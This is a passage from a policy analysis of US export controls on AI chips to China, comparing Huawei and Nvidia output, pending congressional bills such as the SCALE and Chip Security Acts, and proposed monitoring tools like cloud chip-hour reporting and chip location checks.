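That last detail may matter most, because moving from CUDA to Huawei's software is mostly one-time work. Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them switch. Once a company has rewritten its programs, it has less reason to return to Nvidia, even if Washington lifts the controls.

Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests that it doesn't want them to come back. In July 2026 a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August, China began to admit some for ByteDance and Tencent. Each company had American permission for up to 100,000, but most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The US had licensed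 nearly 580,000 chips and few had been delivered, so American refusals cannot be the main reason for the low sales. According to BigGo Finance, both governments were controlling the flow.

However, some of this would probably have happened without export controls. China named hardware as a weakness in its 2017 AI plan, five years before the first AI chip controls. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China has invested more than $150 billion in the chip supply chain since 2014, with up to $47.5 billion more announced in 2024. Huawei also passed Nvidia partly because Nvidia's legal sales collapsed.

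The production figures are much less favorable to China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China made 1–4% as many AI chips as the United States in 2025, measured by computing power, and expect 1–2% in 2026. Blablová and Rahman reported in mid-2025 that fewer than half of the chips SMIC made with its 7 nm process worked, compared with 90% at TSMC. DeepSeek's order of 160,000 chips amounts to about 82,000 H100e, less than half a percent of what Nvidia is expected to ship in 2026, but it would take half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI thinks Huawei can make this year.

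The two sides are partly describing different controls. Restrictions on finished chips give Huawei customers it would otherwise have had to win from Nvidia. Restrictions on lithography machines and HBM limit how many chips Huawei can make for them. Together, these controls seem so far to have changed what Chinese companies buy much faster than what China can produce. The size of the effect is a guess because nobody can observe a China without controls, and the investments Chinese companies are making now may not show results until the 2030s.

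Chatham House argues that rivals will circumvent any single point of control, and cites DeepSeek's models and the advanced phone that Huawei released in 2023. Those examples show that controls don't stop rivals completely, but a control that delays a rival by several years can still be worth having, particularly if the country imposing it has a plan for those years.

The risk is greater for Barnett's plan. If a government wants to monitor chip production, it benefits when China buys from factories that inspectors can visit. Denying China those chips encourages it to build a separate supply chain, which inspectors could enter only with Beijing's permission. That supply chain would also weaken Belfield's inducement, since a country that makes enough of its own chips has little reason to accept inspections in exchange for foreign ones. Barnett would answer that controls on equipment slow its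 growth, and the production figures support him for now, but restrictions on finished chips are harder to reconcile with his aim.

### Fewer companies to regulate, and more riding on each

A concentrated industry makes domestic regulation easier. American officials could learn most of what they want to know about very large training jobs from five cloud companies and a few AI developers. Large companies also have the staff to handle reports and audits. Nvidia, for example, created a board committee on export controls and national security in November 2026, a step that would be a heavy burden for a startup.

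A dominant company can also act faster than the government, as Nvidia did when it stopped selling to Megaspeed long before the official investigation was over. But a company that Nvidia refuses to supply has no obvious way to appeal and few other places to buy chips. When chips are scarce, Nvidia's ordinary decisions about whose order to fill first can matter as much to a small AI developer as a license does.

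Concentration also makes failures spread further. If most of the world's AI chips rely on one company's software, a serious security flaw in it exposes most of the world's AI compute. A flaw in a monitoring device that governments required in every Nvidia chip would have the same effect. An earthquake in Taiwan or a blockade of the island could stop most production of advanced chips, and no other company could quickly replace that output.

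Mergers are another concern. If Samsung and Micron combined, the effective number of HBM suppliers would fall from 2.6 to about 2. The US Federal Trade Commission has sued to block a chip merger before. Nvidia agreed in 2020 to buy Arm, whose processor designs many of its competitors use, for $40 billion, but abandoned the deal in 2022 after the commission sued. A government that valued concentration for its own sake would have had less reason to object to the deal.

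Barnett's proposal for smaller customers raises the same conflict. He would limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and have them rent from large cloud companies, which would keep the hardware in places that governments can track. It would also give those companies more power over who can develop AI. Google already rents capacity to Anthropic, one of the main rivals of its own lab, Google DeepMind. A researcher at Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's compute.

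Chatham House disagrees with Barnett and argues that AI is safer when no single company or country controls every layer. The two positions are partly compatible, because Barnett's case is strongest for factories and lithography machines. Inspectors at TSMC could record Google's, Amazon's and AMD's chips as easily as Nvidia's, so governments could encourage more competition among chip designers and cloud companies without increasing the number of factories they would need to inspect. They would still depend heavily on TSMC and ASML, and on the governments of Taiwan and the Netherlands.

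## Which rules would fit the supply chain better?

A rule is easier to enforce when someone in the supply chain already has the information it depends on. TSMC knows the size of the dies it makes, and a cloud company knows how many hours of computing a customer has used. Nobody knows how much computing power China has in total, but one bill before Congress would make exports depend on that number.

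The main proposals differ in what someone has to measure, who could measure it, what the rule would cost and how companies would probably respond:

| Proposal | What someone must measure | Who could measure it | Main cost | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit tied to China's best chip | Performance and output of Chinese chips | Intelligence agencies and outside analysts, roughly | Lost sales | Nvidia designs to the limit; Huawei conceals its output |
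| Cap on China's total compute | Every chip in China or rented by Chinese companies | Nobody at present | Lost sales, sometimes because of a wrong estimate | Smuggling, renting through intermediaries |
| Equipment controls | Machines, spare parts and repair visits | ASML and other toolmakers | Lost sales for allied companies | Stockpiling, Chinese substitutes |
| Cloud reporting | Customers and the chip-hours they use | Cloud companies | Paperwork, less confidentiality | False names, jobs split among providers |
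| Location verification | How quickly a chip answers a signal | Nvidia or a contractor | New security risks, distrust abroad | Chips kept offline, stolen keys |

### The bills before Congress

On December 8, 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defense bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that it contains three chip measures and that the House could vote on it within days. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), so the chip measures are much more likely to pass than they would be as separate bills.

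| Bill | What it would do | Status on December 9, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress power over advanced chip exports | In the defense bill, not yet law |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to detect whether exported chips have been diverted | In the defense bill, not yet law |
| MATCH Act | Push allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China | In the defense bill in a weaker form, not yet law |
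| Remote Access Security Act | Bring remote access under export control law | Passed the House in January 2026 |
| SCALE Act | Tie export limits to China's own chips and cap its total compute | In committee in the House |

McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that the defense bill would also make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access. A law could settle the doubts about BIS's authority over cloud services.

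### Limits that follow China's own chips

BIS has usually based its limits on American chips. Moolenaar objected to this in an August 25 letter to the Commerce Department, published by the House Select Committee on China (2025). He argued that if Washington always lets China buy a chip one step behind Nvidia's best, China's AI will improve as fast as Nvidia's chips do. He proposed a "rolling technical threshold" slightly above the best chip China can make in commercial quantities, and a separate cap on China's total compute at 10% of America's.

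His SCALE Act of April 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), turned these ideas into a bill. It has a stricter cap on total compute, although ChinaTalk reported that the bill had moved away from one. Commerce would by default refuse any license that takes China and other "countries of concern" above 5% of American compute, including chips their companies rent abroad.

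For individual chips, the bill sets this limit:

highest permitted performance = 1.1 × performance of the best qualifying Chinese chip

To qualify, a chip must be designed by a Chinese company, made in China, and produced in large enough numbers to meet at least 25% of demand.

The table uses three Nvidia chips to compare this with the defense bill. One of them, the B30A, is a Blackwell chip that Nvidia planned for China. Reuters reported in August 2025 that it would have one logic die and about half the B300's computing power, so the table uses half of each B300 figure. The table also assumes that a chip must pass on all three measures (arithmetic, memory bandwidth and links), though the SCALE Act does not specify this.

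| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link speed, one way (TB/s) | SCALE Act, if the 910C qualifies | SCALE Act, if the 950DT qualifies | Defense bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 0.45 | Too high on memory and links | Allowed | Not banned |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 | 0.45 | Too high on all three | Too high on TPP and memory | Not banned; case-by-case review |
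| Nvidia B30A | 27,000 | 4.0 | 0.45 | Too high on all three | Too high on TPP | Banned |
| *SCALE Act limit* | | | | *13,235 TPP; 3.5; 0.44* | *8,800 TPP; 4.4; 1.1* | |

Even if the ban did not cover weaker Blackwell chips, the B30A would still exceed BIS's January 2026 limit of 21,000 TPP. An earlier, stricter House version of the AI Overwatch Act also covered the H200, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*.

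Whether the H20 could be exported under the SCALE Act depends on which Huawei chip Commerce compares it with and how Commerce reads the bill. The text lists "memory capacity bandwidth" as one measure, while the sponsor's summary, the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026), mentions only capacity. If Commerce measured capacity, the H20 would exceed the limit based on Huawei's 910C only on links, by 2%. The bill might not apply to the H20, because it defines AI hardware mainly by existing control categories that Nvidia designed the H20 to avoid, though Commerce could add the chip.

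Huawei may also have no chip that qualifies, in which case the bill requires Commerce to refuse all exports. Chinese companies reportedly ordered about 2 million H200s, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026. If demand is the sum of the two, a chip needs annual production of 875,000 to qualify. Huawei's most common chip, the 950PR, has a production target of 750,000. If some of the H200 orders were duplicates and real demand was 3 million, the 950PR would just qualify. But its memory is so slow that the limit on memory bandwidth would be about 1.8 TB/s, less than half the H20's.

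The bill also copies the January rule's sales cap, which rules out chips made specifically for China. Nvidia's A100 would pass both the sales cap and the 910C limit, but few Chinese companies would want such an old chip now. The bill could therefore block nearly all exports, even though its sponsor presents it as a standard for allowing them.

The cap might have the same effect. AI Frontiers, which favors controlled sales, suggests keeping American compute at 8 or 9 times China's, slightly below its estimate of the current ratio. The next table uses ChinaTalk's medians for China and 15 million H100e for the United States, both for the end of 2025.

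| What counts toward China's total | Room left at 8 to 1 | Room left under a 10% cap | Room left under a 5% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases and domestic chips | 510,000 H100e | 140,000 H100e | None |
| Those plus diverted chips | 60,000 H100e | None | None |
| Those plus diverted and rented chips | None | None | None |

At ChinaTalk's median, rented chips alone would put China over the SCALE Act's 5% cap.

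AI Frontiers adds that American spy agencies are not set up to estimate commercial chip production, and that a yearly estimate would let one mistake affect a whole year of orders. Moolenaar's letter, for instance, relies on the government's disputed figure of 200,000 Huawei chips for 2025. AI Frontiers recommends deciding in advance which mistake would be worse, selling too much or too little, and setting the ratio accordingly.

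A rolling limit also gives Huawei a reason to hide its progress, because every improvement it can mass-produce would let American companies sell stronger competing chips in China. Chinese AI labs would benefit if Washington overestimated Huawei.

### Controls on chipmaking equipment

Equipment is much easier to track than chips. Lithography machines are enormous, only a few companies make them, and the manufacturer's engineers usually install and maintain them, so those engineers know where the machines are. A fab also needs spare parts and repairs for years, so a supplier keeps some influence after the sale. The defense bill would push allies to stop servicing tools at Chinese fabs, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

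The House Select Committee on China blames weak chipmaking equipment for China's weaker chips and its dependence on foreign cloud companies. It says Washington has not taken full advantage of this weakness. McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that the version of the MATCH Act in the defense bill is softer than the original. It would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can currently buy.

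The effect on AI chips could be large. Epoch AI projects that Huawei will produce about 1 million H100e from Chinese memory in 2028, assuming that CXMT expands its HBM production from 30,000 to 100,000 wafers a month over 2027 and 2028. If new controls froze production at 30,000 instead, Huawei's output from Chinese memory would fall by more than half, a loss of roughly 550,000 H100e a year, equivalent to 550,000 H200s. This estimate assumes that CXMT would otherwise have expanded steadily and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a chip.

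This would take time, and Chinese companies could buy equipment before the rules took effect, as they did with HBM in December 2024. They could also buy more from Chinese toolmakers, which Washington could slow by restricting the lenses, pumps and valves they import. But parts are harder to control than complete machines because they have more suppliers and many other uses.

Allied companies would lose much of the revenue. The Coalition for Prosperous America's *In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models* notes that the MATCH Act would need support from allies such as the EU, Japan and South Korea. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China has already objected to all three measures in the defense bill. Equipment controls could also worsen the worldwide memory shortage, since CXMT needs similar machines to make ordinary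 DRAM.

### What cloud companies could report

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 proposals for governing AI through hardware and rated how soon each could work. Among methods for monitoring how people use chips, the simplest are the closest to ready:

| Method | Ansari's rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Billing and usage records | Deployable now | They miss companies' private chips and are split among providers |
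| Software that recognizes AI training | Deployable now for cooperative users | Nobody has systematically tested it against users who try to hide |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now as a rough check | It cannot distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation |
| Checking customers' identities | Near-term | A customer can go to another provider |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | No working prototype |

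Ansari describes one proposal in which cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and flag large totals, without looking at the customer's data or code. A threshold of 1 million chip-hours would have triggered a warning about 20 days into DeepSeek's V3 run, which used 2.788 million.

A limit in chip-hours would also avoid the November rule's problem with short rentals. Renting 1,000 H100s for a day uses 24,000 chip-hours, less than 1% of what it took to train V3.

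Customers could divide their work among four providers so that no provider saw a million chip-hours. This would be easy for inference, because each copy of a model can run separately. Splitting a training run would be much harder, since its chips have to exchange data constantly. Chip-hour reporting therefore suits a rule about training better than one about how widely a company can deploy a model.

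President Biden's executive order set a much higher reporting threshold for computing clusters, at 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed, nearly 25 times the size of DeepSeek's cluster.

Software that detects AI training can be wrong about most of the jobs it flags, even when its overall accuracy is high. Ansari cites software that identified training jobs with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 jobs, 100 of them AI training, and the software is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds. It would flag 95 real training jobs and 495 others, so only about one in six flagged jobs would be AI training. That is good enough for choosing which jobs to inspect more closely, but not for cutting off customers automatically.

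Customer checks work only if the rules define a Chinese customer well. The SCALE Act would cover any company more than 10% beneficially owned by citizens or companies from China or other countries of concern. As written, this would include an American startup whose Chinese founder owns 15%. Cloud companies would have to collect a lot of personal information to apply this definition, and customers could still evade it by naming false owners.

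Moolenaar's letter proposes letting Chinese companies rent chips up to the same limit that applies to chips they buy. Cloud companies would have to check customers' identities, keep records of each job, and block military users and leading-edge training runs. This would not work with a cloud company that wants to protect its customers or is beyond Washington's reach.

### Checking where a chip is

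Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 after reports of large-scale smuggling, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The act's best-known proposal is to use the chips themselves to help verify their location.

A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures the delay. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so

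greatest possible distance in km ≈ 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 300 kilometers away, which is consistent with a data center in Johor, Malaysia. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a response but can't make the signal travel faster. Congestion or a roundabout route can also cause delays, so a slow response doesn't prove that the chip has moved, and the test is most useful when the server is near the chip.

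The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says that working prototypes exist and that Nvidia agrees it could do this in software. The chips already report data such as temperature and power use, so sending another short message should add little overhead.

Someone could evade a location check by keeping the chip offline, though that could alert investigators, or by copying its secret key to a machine in the approved location. The checks also don't identify who is using the chip, so INF Tech's rented chips in Indonesia would have passed. Location checks are best suited to catching chips that someone moves after the sale, as in the alleged Supermicro scheme.

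The security objection is more serious. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia in July 2025 about possible "backdoors" in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had any and argued that building in remote controls would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. The objection is weaker against a location check than against a remote off switch, because a location check does not need the ability to shut down a chip. But foreign buyers would still have to trust that the software does nothing else and has no serious flaws. Lawmakers have recognized part of the problem. An amendment drafted in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) would have required a study of how easily someone could tamper with such methods and what it would cost to do so at scale.

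The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March 2026 would not necessarily require location checks. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) explains that Commerce could choose other methods, such as periodic inspections, and would have up to a year to impose a requirement. At its 2026 pace, Nvidia would ship another 23 million H100 equivalents in that year.

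Rehman, who says she has no legal background, also worries that an owner could prepare for periodic inspections. Surprise visits would be better and wouldn't require a full count. If 10% of a data center's chips are missing, an inspector who checks 30 randomly chosen serial numbers has a 96% chance of finding at least one missing chip (1 − 0.9³⁰). If 1% are missing, the chance is only 26%.

More ambitious proposals would have the chip count its own operations and stop when it reaches a licensed limit. One design adds 10,000 small security circuits, which would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another puts a separate guard processor in a sealed case, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to 4 years and that the chips would take another 4 years to become common. Even if work started immediately, such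 a system would not become useful until sometime between about 2032 and 2035. Ansari argues that the system should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because no chip can be completely tamper-proof.

### Should American companies sell AI chips to China?

McGuire and others at the Council on Foreign Relations would ban the sales. Under a ban, exporters would not need to know how many chips Huawei makes or what share of the world's compute China has. In Senate testimony in June, Feith (2026) said Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. If so, even an old American chip could be a large improvement for a Chinese lab. A ban costs Nvidia little while it can sell all its chips elsewhere, but that could change when the chip shortage ends. A ban alone would also do nothing about smuggling or rented chips.

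People who want to keep China a set distance behind disagree about how to measure that distance. The Trump administration has reportedly planned to sell chips about 18 months behind the best American ones. AI Frontiers proposes selling chips that match China's own widely available ones, in limited quantities. This is a partial return to American policy before 2022, which generally aimed for a lead of one or two generations in important technologies. The AI Frontiers proposal avoids giving China the benefit of Nvidia's progress, but it requires estimates of Chinese production and total compute, which analysts have had trouble making.

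Jensen Huang argues for selling more widely. According to Techkoll, he told Congress that earlier generations of chips should be available to China so that it stays dependent on American technology. Moolenaar shares part of this goal, since the SCALE Act aims partly to crowd Chinese hardware out of its home market. Huang's argument is plausible because moving software away from CUDA is costly. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* adds that controls have spread into areas where the security benefit is questionable.

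However, customers become dependent only if they can buy the chips, and Beijing has restricted imports of the H200. Their dependence is useful to Washington mainly if Washington might one day cut off the supply, and that possibility gives Chinese companies a good reason to support Huawei. Huang's case would be much stronger if Beijing let companies buy freely and they kept choosing Nvidia.

Chatham House doubts that any single point of control will hold for long, and recommends that governments rely less on chip controls. This advice makes the most sense for models already in circulation. Chip controls could not recall GLM-5.3 after Z.ai let anyone download it, but better defenses against hacking would still help. For models that developers have not yet trained, the alternatives to chip controls have measurement problems of their own. Tests of dangerous abilities usually require access to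 the model, and the US government has no authority to make DeepSeek or Moonshot provide it before release.
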